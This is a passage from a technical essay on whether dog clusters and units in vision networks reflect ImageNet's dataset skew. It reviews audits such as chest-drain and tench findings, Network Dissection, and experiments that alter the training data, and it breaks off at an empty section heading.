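In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) clustered photographs by their activations in InceptionV1. Their theory is about polytopes, which are regions of activation space where the rest of the network acts as a single linear formula. They argue that groups of neighbouring polytopes may have clearer meanings than single units, which often respond to unrelated things. One unit seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles.

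They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves out isolated ones. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, and some in mixed4c corresponded to particular kinds of animal. The examples they show come from the layer's first branch, which has 1x1 filters, whereas Bozoukov found animal features mainly in the 5x5 branch. Photographs of an animal can therefore form a cluster in a branch that does not specialise in animals.

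Similar photographs may end up close together in almost any network, so a cluster with one meaning may reveal little about how this network works. Black and colleagues expect small regions to have a single meaning because networks transform similar inputs in similar ways. They compared trained and untrained networks only on the density of polytope boundaries, so it is unclear how much training contributed to the clusters.

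The examples may also favour common subjects. The clusters were chosen at random, which guards against picking only the best ones, but only from those with enough images. For instance, if the minimum were 100 images from ImageNet's validation set, a cluster of terriers could easily qualify, but a cluster of teapots could not, because the set has only 50 teapot images.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the missing kind of control for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fitted sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature.

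In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, particularly at larger sizes. They were nearly useless only in a control that replaced each word's representation with new noise every time it occurred. Consistent inputs were apparently enough to produce easily explained features.

Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words in every layer, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to specific words in later layers. In a vision network, the equivalent of a feature tied to specific words might be a cluster of photographs with the same colours or background. These results show why a recognisable cluster is not enough to establish that a network has learned something, though they do not show that dog clusters would appear in an untrained vision network.

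### When the autoencoder learns from different photographs

A sparse autoencoder has its own training set, which may differ from the network's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used ImageNet-1k photographs to fit autoencoders to CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text, and to DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

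CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's breed labels, but its autoencoder may still devote a large part of the dictionary to dogs. The autoencoder learns by reducing its average error over ImageNet photographs, about 12% of which show dogs. A large number of dog features would then be evidence about the photographs used to fit the autoencoder, not about CLIP's training data. For the same reason, the dictionary may lack features for things that CLIP represents but ImageNet rarely shows.

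Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then searched DINOv2's 24,576 features for an equivalent and found one that was active on the Brazilian images. But the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps, so they concluded that it did not reliably detect Brazil.

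Checking a second collection was sensible, but the lamps alone do not show whether this is a Brazil detector or a lamp detector. If ImageNet has few pictures of Brazil, even a good Brazil detector will have other things among its top ImageNet images. An analyst would have to compare the activation values, which should be low for the lamps if it detects Brazil and high if it detects lamps.

Stevens and colleagues also test features by changing them. They alter one feature's value, reconstruct the activations and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that any change in the output comes from their edit. Altering features for bird markings, for example, changed which species the system identified. The analyst still uses photographs to choose which features to test, but the test shows whether a feature affects the output, which top images alone cannot show.

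### Checking a suspected dog cluster

Automated searches can examine many clusters at once, but an analyst can check a single one by hand:

1. Record which collection the photographs came from and how many show dogs, cats and other furry animals. Inspect a few hundred by eye, because labels miss dogs in photographs of something else.
2. Draw about 100 photographs at random from the cluster, plus a few from each band of activation. Keep the top-activating photographs separate.
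3. Mix these samples with random samples from the whole collection, and ask someone who does not know which is which to describe them. If the random samples also seem to have a theme, the collection may be responsible.
4. Calculate the enrichment and the binomial probability for dogs and for the likeliest alternatives, using only the random sample. Require a lower probability if the cluster came from a search through many others.
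5. Keep the network fixed and use a collection with equal numbers of dogs, cats, wolves, sheep and shaggy rugs. For a cluster of images, assign the new photographs to the existing clusters instead of forming new ones. For a unit, compare activation values as well as rankings, since every collection has a top nine.
6. Repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If dogs are just as enriched there, the cluster may reflect how alike the photographs are, or the network's design, and not anything it learned.
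7. Switch off the units or feature and measure the change in loss separately for dogs, cats and other subjects. If only dogs suffer, "dog" is a reasonable name. If cats suffer equally, "pet" is better. If nothing changes, the network may not depend on the group at all.

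## Audits that find dataset skew through a network's clusters

Dataset auditors take a collection whose faults nobody has listed, run it through a network, and use the resulting clusters to find out what is overrepresented. This reverses the reasoning of an analyst checking a dog cluster, who usually knows that ImageNet-1k has many dogs and wants to find out whether they explain the cluster.

Most audits follow similar steps. The auditor runs the images through a network and records the activations. An algorithm groups the images or units, or a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features. Someone then inspects example images and names each group. The auditor compares how common each group is across classes, across datasets, or between correct and incorrect predictions.

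The kind of skew an audit can find depends on what it compares. A collection may have too many images of one category, as ImageNet-1k arguably has of dogs. A category may usually appear with the same background or object, as when a dog breed is nearly always photographed in snow. Two whole datasets may also differ in what they show. An audit within one class can link a breed to snow but cannot detect an excess of dogs. If the collection has labels, counting them is a simpler way to find such an excess.

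### Chest drains in X-rays

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain.

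The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and only 0.77 for those without. The cases without drains matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers unlabelled subgroups and a good average hides poor results on some of them. A subgroup's rarity can contribute to poor results but does not fully explain them. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 13% of the total. It found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which were rarer at 5% of the total, although there were only 29 of them.

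After the radiologist's discovery, the researchers ran k-means on the network's activations for the pneumothorax X-rays, using two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters with the largest difference in error rates, ignoring any with 100 X-rays or fewer. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 84% of the X-rays in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one.

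In the low-error cluster, 84% of the X-rays had a drain, only 1.05 times the base rate of 80%. The high-error cluster is more informative, because 83% of its X-rays had no drain, about four times the base rate of 20%. But if k-means had produced only these two clusters, the high-error one would contain about 6% of the pneumothorax X-rays and a quarter of those without drains, leaving most of the cases that worried the radiologist in the low-error cluster.

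The same procedure revealed little about MURA, a collection of bone X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of images in the high-error cluster and 26% in the low-error cluster, even though the network was better at detecting abnormal X-rays with hardware (an AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 overall). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a more general reason why clustering can miss a subgroup. Training tends to make networks ignore variation that does not help with the task, so images that differ only in such ways may not form separate clusters.

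Later work supports the view that networks use the drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks trained to detect pneumothorax were consistently more confident when an X-ray showed a drain, in both ChestX-ray14 and a second collection, CheXpert. ChestX-ray14's labels may make this worse. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that they came from radiology reports and that some positive labels belong to X-rays taken after treatment. That audit therefore repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

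### A fish class full of people

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that summarises which of InceptionV1's units are most active for each ImageNet class. For every photograph and layer, the tool takes each unit's highest activation anywhere in the image and records the strongest units, up to 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how often each unit is recorded for each class. It also records the five units in the previous layer that contribute most to each unit. A ranking algorithm combines these counts into a small graph of units and connections for the class.

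In the graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the early layers had many units for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Units for scales and fish bodies first appeared in mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues looked at the photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. They then checked the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no units for people in its graph.

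This worked well as an audit because the researchers used the units to find a skew that anyone can confirm by looking at the photographs. It is weaker evidence about how InceptionV1 recognises a tench, because units that respond to hands will be active whenever a photograph shows hands, whether or not identifying the fish depends on those units.

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) tested the link more directly by altering photographs to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class. When the class was "tench", human hands and faces appeared in some of the altered images. People in a photograph therefore seem to make at least that network more likely to predict "tench", but they may not be necessary for the prediction. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested a network on photographs from Google Images.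 The network recognised 40 out of 40 tench held by people and 39 out of 40 in a net, and its accuracy dropped only for tench underwater. The skew that most affects accuracy may be that the training photographs usually show the fish out of the water.

### Watermarks and the units that detect them

Some skews, such as a recurring watermark, have nothing to do with the subject of a photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which can reveal that a network relies on such a feature. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as clustering explanations of individual predictions for people to inspect. Each explanation is a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the network's answer. If a watermark is always in the same corner, the heatmaps will look alike even when the photographs do not. However, the method takes a lot of human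 inspection and may miss marks that vary in shape or position.

Bykov and colleagues' own method, DORA, looks for unusual units and does not need any photographs. It first computes several images that strongly activate each unit in a layer. It then runs those images through the network and records the average response of every unit in the layer, which gives each unit a list of numbers. The distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

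distance = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

This distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 0.71 if they are perpendicular. An outlier-detection algorithm then picks out the units that are unusually far from their neighbours.

In ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, unit 154 was one of the outliers, and its computed images resembled Chinese characters. The researchers added random Chinese characters to ordinary photographs, and the unit's activation distinguished these from the originals with an AUC of 0.94. Several neighbouring units also responded to the characters. They found similar units in two other ImageNet networks, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, including one in DenseNet121 that detected Latin letters.

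ImageNet-1k has no watermark class, but when the researchers ran the computed images for ResNet18's text units through the whole network, its predictions included "carton", a class that earlier work had linked to Chinese watermarks. An auditor can therefore check the photographs in that class.

DORA avoids the skew of an analysis set, but it would probably miss an excess of dogs because it looks for units unlike the others in a layer. A dog unit in an ImageNet network is likely to have many similar neighbours, and it becomes less of an outlier as their number grows.

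### How ConceptScope audits a dataset

Many audits rely on people to decide whether a pattern belongs to the object. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers saw the five photographs that most activated a unit, along with heatmaps and exaggerated versions of those photographs. If most workers thought the unit responded to the background or to a separate object, the researchers classified it as spurious.

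In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) automated this decision. They examined datasets with class labels using CLIP, the network trained on images and text. CLIP divides each image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, and the layer they chose produces 1,024 activations for each patch. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on these activations from ImageNet-1k's training photographs. A feature's score for an image is its average activation over the image.

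They discarded features that never scored above 0.5, which had no clear meaning, and those that averaged more than 0.1, which were active in too many images. This left 3,103 features. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named each one from the five images that activated it most, with the inactive regions hidden. Naming them cost about $7. The later steps do not use the names.

The next step sorts features into three types for each class. A target feature is needed to recognise the class, such as a turtle's shell. A context feature accompanies the class but is not essential, such as sand. A bias feature is a context feature that is unusually strong in that class.

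To separate target features from context features, Choi and Lim test the 20 strongest features on 128 photographs of the class. They measure how closely CLIP matches each photograph to the class name, then repeat this with the feature's region hidden and with only that region visible. These measurements give two ratios:

necessity = match for the whole image / match with the region hidden

sufficiency = match for the region alone / match for the whole image

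The alignment score is the average of necessity and sufficiency, taken over the photographs. In one photograph of a freight car, the match is 0.25 for the whole image, 0.20 with the train hidden and 0.27 with only the train visible. The necessity is therefore 0.25/0.20, or 1.25, and the sufficiency is 0.27/0.25, or 1.08, which gives this photograph a score of about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks hardly changes the match, and showing only the tracks lowers it, so the tracks are context.

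A feature counts as a target feature if its alignment score is high relative to the class's other features. Any remaining feature counts as a bias feature if its average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean. In ImageNet, the audit found that about 75% of leatherback sea turtle photographs were taken on beaches and 15% underwater. It also found links between mannequins and necklaces, and between bridegrooms and East Asian settings.

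One weakness is that the rule for bias features compares different features within a class, not the same feature across classes. If sky is prominent in photographs of every outdoor class, it could count as a bias feature for all of them, even though it is not unusually strong in any of them. Dividing a feature's strength in one class by its strength in the whole dataset would help. The average of 2.45 bias features per class is also hard to interpret. If the strengths of a class's 15 context features follow a bell curve, two or three will be above the threshold however carefully the photographs were collected.

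### How well the features match known labels

Choi and Lim first checked whether single features could detect labelled objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions. For each label, they chose the best feature and threshold on training images, then tested them on new images. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.72. Captions from two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, scored 0.58 and 0.43. The comparison favours the features, because the researchers used labelled examples to tune them but not the captions.

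The alignment score also depends on hiding the right part of the image. On 2,000 images with outlined objects, the features' regions scored 0.399 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for the two vision-language models. The features were better at locating large regions, such as lakes, than small objects. If a feature's region covers only part of an object, hiding that region may leave enough of the object visible to make the feature seem unnecessary.

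The most relevant test used datasets with known skews. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 95% of waterbirds have a water background. Choi and Lim used their bias features to retrieve the ten test images most strongly associated with each known attribute, then counted how many had it. All ten did in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which most people with blond hair are women. On three versions of NICO++, which links each of six classes to a different setting, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. These results show that the features can find a strong, known skew, but not how many unknown skews they miss.

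### Telling whole datasets apart

Two datasets can differ even if neither has an obvious fault within a class. In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a game in which a program has to identify the dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with much larger collections. They trained a network on a million images each from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (web images paired with text), and DataComp (images from the web archive Common Crawl).

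The network identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to look through the training images. The other dataset combinations in the table include LAION, which also comes from Common Crawl.

| Datasets | Accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 92.7% | 33.3% |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% | 33.3% |
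| CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8% | 33.3% |
| All six datasets tested | 69.2% | 16.7% |

The network might have been detecting traces of image compression, so Liu and He shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels for both training and testing. Accuracy was still 78.4%. To check for memorisation, they split YFCC into three random sets and trained networks to tell the sets apart. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so the method does not find differences between random samples of the same dataset.

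The real datasets seem to differ in content as well as technical traces. Liu and He took a network trained only to identify which dataset an image came from, then trained just a final linear layer on its activations to classify ImageNet-1k photographs. The resulting classifier was right 27.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights.

High accuracy shows that the datasets differ but not how. The human participants mentioned people and scenery in YFCC, cartoons in CC and white backgrounds in DataComp, but their low scores suggest that such clues explain only part of the difference. Liu and He call the form of the bias "largely unclear". Zeng, Yin and Liu followed this up in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. According to Choi and Lim, that paper summarises image captions to describe each dataset's overall characteristics but does not provide detailed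 statistics for individual images.

The test also cannot show which dataset is skewed. If dogs made up 12% of one dataset and 1% of another, the difference would help a network tell the two datasets apart, but the right proportion would depend on what the datasets were for.

### Auditing with a skewed network

The auditing network also learned from a particular set of images, which could make the audit circular. If most seabirds in CLIP's training images were over water, for example, CLIP might treat the ocean as an identifying feature of an albatross. An audit based on CLIP would then classify the ocean as a target feature and miss a real bias.

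Choi and Lim tested this possibility by cutting out 100 photographs of albatrosses and pasting the birds onto ocean and forest backgrounds. On average, CLIP matched the word "albatross" more strongly with the ocean images (0.281) than with the forest images (0.252). But the alignment score depends on how the match changes when part of an image is removed, and it was consistently higher for the bird than for either background.

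| Feature | Score on ocean background | Score on forest background |
|---|---|---|
| Seabird | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Ocean | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Forest | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The method therefore classified the ocean correctly despite CLIP's preference, but this is only one example. Choi and Lim also repeated the sorting with three versions of CLIP trained on different data. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

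But the three versions may share some skew. One was trained on LAION and another on DataComp, both drawn from Common Crawl. In Liu and He's experiments with three datasets at a time, accuracy fell below 80% in only four of the 20 combinations, and all four included both LAION and DataComp. Agreement between networks trained on such similar collections is weaker evidence than agreement between networks trained on unrelated ones.

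These checks concern the alignment scores, not the dictionary of features. Choi and Lim acknowledge that the dictionary is limited to what CLIP represents. In response to concerns about ImageNet, they note that the autoencoder did not use ImageNet's class labels and that the features also worked on photographs of food and scenes. But the dictionary may still favour dogs, as with the autoencoders that Stevens and colleagues fitted to ImageNet photographs. Choi and Lim's dictionary has separate features for puppies, groups of dogs and dog leashes.

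Circularity is a bigger problem when an audit finds no skew than when it finds some. If an audit flags beaches in photographs of sea turtles, a person can check the finding by counting the beaches without CLIP. If it flags nothing, the dataset may be balanced, or the auditing network may not represent whatever is skewed. A person can catch some of the missed skews by looking at a random sample of the images.

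### From skewed data to a particular network

Confirming a skew in a dataset, however carefully, does not establish that it explains a cluster in a given network. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) found that ResNet-101 also associates tench with human faces. The paper suggests that the data is responsible, since ResNet-101 and InceptionV1 have different designs. That is plausible, but both networks learned from ImageNet, so comparing them cannot show what either would have learned from different photographs.

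Networks can also respond differently to the same skew. Some of ImageNet's training photographs of Granny Smith apples have watermarks. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) altered images to make networks more confident that they showed this apple. Text appeared in the images altered for one network but not in those altered for two others, Swin and ConvNeXt. Those two had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may have weakened the association between the apple and text, though the paper says this needs more analysis.

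A unit may even come from a dataset that the auditor is not examining. Bykov and colleagues further trained the DenseNet121 network with the Latin-letter unit on CheXpert's chest X-rays. The unit's AUC for detecting letters was 0.84 before this training and 0.81 after. The network had already learned to detect letters from ImageNet, but someone who found the unit after the X-ray training might blame CheXpert.

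A network's activations can also reveal skew in image collections it was not trained on. Liu and He took a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. The classifier correctly identified whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp 76.2% of the time.

Testing the effect of a suspected feature provides better evidence. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found images that contained a spurious feature but not the object it usually accompanies, and four ImageNet classifiers still gave them the object's label. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's validation photographs by the strength of their target and bias features, then tested 34 networks. Accuracy was highest when both kinds of feature were strong and lowest when both were weak. But unusual photographs may be harder to classify for other reasons, and neither test shows whether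 a cluster would have formed without the skew. Finding that out requires changing the training photographs and retraining the network.

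## Experiments that change the training data

To test whether the dogs in ImageNet produce the groups that respond to dogs, researchers have to change the photographs or the labels, retrain the network, and analyze both versions in the same way. The analysis has to stay the same because analyzing a network with a different set of images can change a unit's name even when the network hasn't changed, as the comparison of Pascal with ADE20k showed.

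### How Network Dissection names a unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) analyses every network with the same set of images, called Broden. Broden combines five image collections and has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most of its images have labels that mark exactly which pixels a concept covers.

The method records a unit's activation at every position in every image and finds the level that only the top 0.5% exceed. It then enlarges the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and marks the areas above that level. To compare these areas with a concept, it calculates the intersection over union (IoU):

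IoU = area where the unit is active and the concept is present / area where at least one of these is true

The intersection and union areas are totals over all images with labels of the relevant kind. The unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU and counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

This threshold of 0.04 is fairly low. Suppose dogs cover 1% of the total area, and a unit is active on 0.5% of it, with 40% of that active area on dogs. The overlap is 0.2% of the total and the union is 1.3%, so the IoU is 0.15. The unit would pass the threshold with only about 12% of its active area on dogs, although that is still about 12 times what chance would give. Concepts that cover large areas are at a disadvantage. If houses covered 5% of the total, a unit that was active only on houses could score no more than 0.1.

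Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the method's names for units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For the units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. When the researchers replaced the layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them, which preserve all the information in the layer, the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Single units are therefore worth counting, at least in this network, even though Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in a language model looked as meaningful as its units.

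### Dog detectors in networks trained on scenes

Bau and colleagues trained several network designs from scratch, with separate copies for ImageNet and Places. The networks trained on Places had detectors for more distinct concepts, perhaps because a scene usually contains several objects. When they retrained AlexNet on Places three times with new random starting weights, the number of detectors stayed about the same, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

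We can learn little about dog detectors from this measure because it counts each concept once. A network with 50 dog detectors scores the same for them as a network with one. The ImageNet copies might even have covered fewer concepts because so many of their units responded to dogs.

The individual units are more informative. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show the best detectors for several objects in three networks trained on Places365, and all three had dog detectors.

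| Network trained on Places365 | IoU of the two best dog units | IoU of the two best house units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.216 and 0.193 | 0.142 and 0.087 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.203 and 0.108 | 0.137 and 0.115 |
| VGG-16 | 0.205 and 0.112 | 0.070 and 0.070 |

So a network can develop dog units without breed labels or a dataset designed to contain many dogs. The scene network that rrshaban used for DeepDream may therefore have had dog units too, even though no dogs appeared in the pictures it produced.

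In each of the three networks, the best dog unit matched dogs more closely than the best house unit matched houses, although houses are presumably more common in photographs of places. This supports the idea that dogs are easy to detect because they look alike, but only weakly, because houses also tend to fill more of a picture, which limits their IoU. Some of the dog units may also respond to animals in general; one in the GoogLeNet trained on Places365 responded to both horses and dogs.

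Changing the input can nearly eliminate a type of detector. Bau and colleagues examined one network that had learned to add colour to grey photographs. It had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it had never received colour as input. The colour division that persists under Places365 probably also depends on colour photographs.

### A dog unit that became a waterfall unit

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of this work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) followed individual units as the training data changed. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places365, and they also did the reverse.

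Unit 15 in the last convolutional layer of the first network responded to white dogs at the start and to waterfalls at the end. In between, its best-matching concepts included "white" and "crystalline". Two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the second network, several units became dog detectors, including one that had previously responded to hair. Zhou and colleagues attribute the new dog detectors to the mix of categories in ImageNet.

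This experiment is direct evidence that training data can change what a unit responds to, because the network's design and the analysis set stayed the same and the researchers could follow the same unit throughout. The new dataset's influence was limited, though. When the training moved from ImageNet to Places365, 139 of the layer's 256 units kept their concept, and 135 did in the other direction.

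Most of the units that changed moved to a concept that resembled their earlier one. Of the 117 that changed in the first network, Zhou and colleagues judged that 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour and 13 to a similar type of object. They found no clear similarity for the other eight. Unit 15 may have responded to bright, fluffy white surfaces all along, with dogs as the best example in one dataset and waterfalls in the other.

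Some of the 117 changes might have happened without a new dataset, because units also change roles while a network trains on a single dataset. In an AlexNet trained only on Places, two units responded to roads before one became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. A copy of the ImageNet-trained network that continued training on ImageNet would have provided a baseline.

A larger problem for the dog question is that switching from ImageNet to Places changes too much at once, as in the DeepDream comparisons. The waterfall unit shows that the data matters, but not which property of the data is responsible.

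### The same photographs with broader labels

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) changed the labels but kept the photographs. They used three sets from BREEDS, which arranges ImageNet classes in a hierarchy based on visual similarity. Each broad class in these sets combines four ImageNet classes. One set, living-17, has 17 broad classes of living things, including dogs, wolves, foxes, domestic cats and bears.

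At 1,300 training photographs per ImageNet class, living-17 has about 88,400, of which 5,200 (5.9%) show dogs. Every other broad class has the same share of photographs and the same number of labels, so dogs have no advantage in this set from either.

Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks to name only the broad class. They then tried to recover the original ImageNet classes by clustering validation photographs within each broad class, using the networks' activations. For dogs, this tests whether the breeds form separate clusters in a network that only had to output "dog". The clustering method starts with each photograph as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that, when combined, least increase the spread within clusters.

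They scored the clusters in two ways. One score was purity, the share of photographs that belong to the most common ImageNet class in their cluster. In an early test on VGG-16, the purity for living-17 was 36%, which is not far above chance. With 50 validation photographs of each kind, splitting a broad class at random into four equal clusters would give an average purity of about 31%, because one kind always happens to be the most common in a cluster.

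The second score, adjusted mutual information (AMI), corrects for such luck. Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing a photograph's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class:

AMI = (MI − MI expected by chance) / (highest possible MI − MI expected by chance)

A score of 0 means the clusters match the classes no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Networks trained on the natural hierarchy scored low in every layer, though above 0. VGG-16 still put 83% of the living-17 photographs in the right broad class. Apparently a network can recognise a dog reliably without sorting dogs into breeds, as the granularity explanation predicts.

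A network with weak clusters may still encode the differences between breeds in a form that clustering does not pick up. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict the original classes. Accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while cluster quality went up and down.

### What happens when the broad classes make no sense

Nguyen and Kornblith's next experiment used entity-13, a dataset that groups 52 ImageNet classes into 13 broad classes such as birds, furniture and wheeled vehicles. They reassigned the 52 classes to the broad classes at random, still four to each, so one label might cover a bird, a chair, a lizard and a truck. The photographs, the number of labels and the number of photographs per label all stayed the same.

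The original classes now formed much clearer clusters in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, especially in the later layers. The same thing happened when the researchers shuffled living-17. They suggest that a network can treat four similar kinds of animal alike, but has to learn separate features for four things that have little in common and then combine those features to produce the label. The task was only slightly harder, with ResNet-50's accuracy on the broad classes falling from 92.2% to 88.3%.

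The result supports visual likeness as an explanation. The numbers of labels and photographs alone do not determine the clusters, because neither number changed. Merging 118 dog breeds into one label should therefore have a different effect from merging 118 unrelated classes.

However, some of the improvement may come from the test rather than the training. Nguyen and Kornblith clustered the photographs within each label, and birds are easier to separate from trucks than from other birds, even in a network with random weights. Clustering the shuffled groups in an untrained network would show how much of the improvement occurs without training.

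### Breed labels and photographs of pets

Nguyen and Kornblith also compared ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs with either broad or exact labels. They ran both on four other image collections and clustered the activations. For photographs of flowers, aerial views of land and car models, training on exact labels made the clusters only slightly purer.

The exception was Oxford-IIIT Pets, which covers 37 dog and cat breeds. There, exact labels improved the clusters considerably. This result comes closest to a direct test of label granularity for dogs, because the number of dog photographs stayed the same and finer labels made the network's activations separate the breeds better.

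The improvement is notable because living-17 has only four kinds of dog and four of domestic cat, so at most eight of the 37 breeds in the pet collection can have had their own label during training. Either the clusters for those breeds improved a great deal, or learning to separate them also improved the clusters for other breeds. A score for each breed could show which explanation is right.

A large and varied collection of training photographs can make up for missing labels. The comparison also included BYOL, which had learned from all of ImageNet without labels. It formed purer clusters of pets than the networks trained on the smaller BREEDS sets, even those trained with labels for some of the breeds.

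But a network trained on all of ImageNet with labels separated the pets better than BYOL did. It also separated car models better, although ImageNet has only general labels for cars, such as "sports car". Breed labels therefore cannot fully explain the better pet clusters, since training with labels seems to help with fine distinctions more generally.

### Different runs, different clusters

If the dataset determined the clusters completely, training the same design again on the same photographs should produce the same clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith tested this by training VGG-16 three times with different random starting weights. In each layer, the three networks had very similar AMI scores but different clusters.

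The clusters were compared using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two runs agree on whether a pair of photographs belongs in the same cluster. It is 0 for unrelated clusters and 1 for identical ones. The scores were low for most layers. The clustering method has no random element, so the differences must have come from the networks.

The runs agreed much better in the last layers of the networks trained on the shuffled hierarchy, which also had the clearest clusters. Low agreement may therefore be common where a layer has no strong groups. These results concern groups within a broad class, so they do not show that networks differ in whether they separate dogs from cats. But an analyst who finds a cluster of dogs lying on grass, for example, should check whether it appears in a second network before attributing it to the dataset.

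Cluster quality can also depend on the network's architecture. A vision transformer trained on entity-13 separated the original classes less clearly than ResNet-50 did, so comparisons of datasets need to keep the architecture fixed.

### Pictures computed for altered classes

Feature visualisation computes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. The image might reflect the photographs the network learned from or the method that produced it. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a second network to make such images look realistic. That network had learned from ImageNet, so it could have added realistic details that the unit did not require.

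To test this, they trained three networks on 2,000 classes each. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes, and half were copies with altered photographs. For one network, they cut each copied photograph into quarters and rearranged them; for another, they swapped the colour channels; and for the third, they blurred the images. The same generator then produced cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred images to match each network's altered classes, so the images depended on what the visualised network had learned.

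Many of the dog images showed patches of fur instead of a whole dog on four legs. For a second test, Nguyen and colleagues chose five classes with this kind of problem, including the Irish terrier, the tabby cat and the school bus. They moved each class's canonical photographs, which show the whole object in a typical view, into a new class. They then added altered copies of photographs to bring each class up to about 1,300 images, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes.

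The images computed for the new classes showed whole objects, such as an Irish terrier standing up, while those for the remaining photographs still looked like fragments. Only 4% of the original Irish terrier photographs (about 50 of 1,300) were canonical, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. The images computed for the original terrier class probably showed fur because most of its photographs were close-ups or unusual views.

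The share of canonical photographs does not explain every case. Images for cups, where 18% of the photographs were canonical, were a problem, while images for joysticks, where the share was 19%, often showed the whole object. Even so, the test shows that the views within a class affect what appears in a visualisation, which may partly explain why DeepDream produces so many dog faces and so few whole dogs.

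The visualisations by Nguyen and colleagues reveal less about hidden groups of dog units because they show output units. The network has one output unit per label, and training directly rewards each one for responding to its own class. Adding a label always adds an output unit, but it need not create any new units in the middle of the network.

They also trained networks on a tenth and a quarter of ImageNet's photographs. The images for the output units got worse but stayed recognisable, so units for a class can evidently form with about 130 photographs. The experiment does not test whether dogs benefit from being common, because every class shrank by the same proportion.

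### Faces as a comparison for dogs

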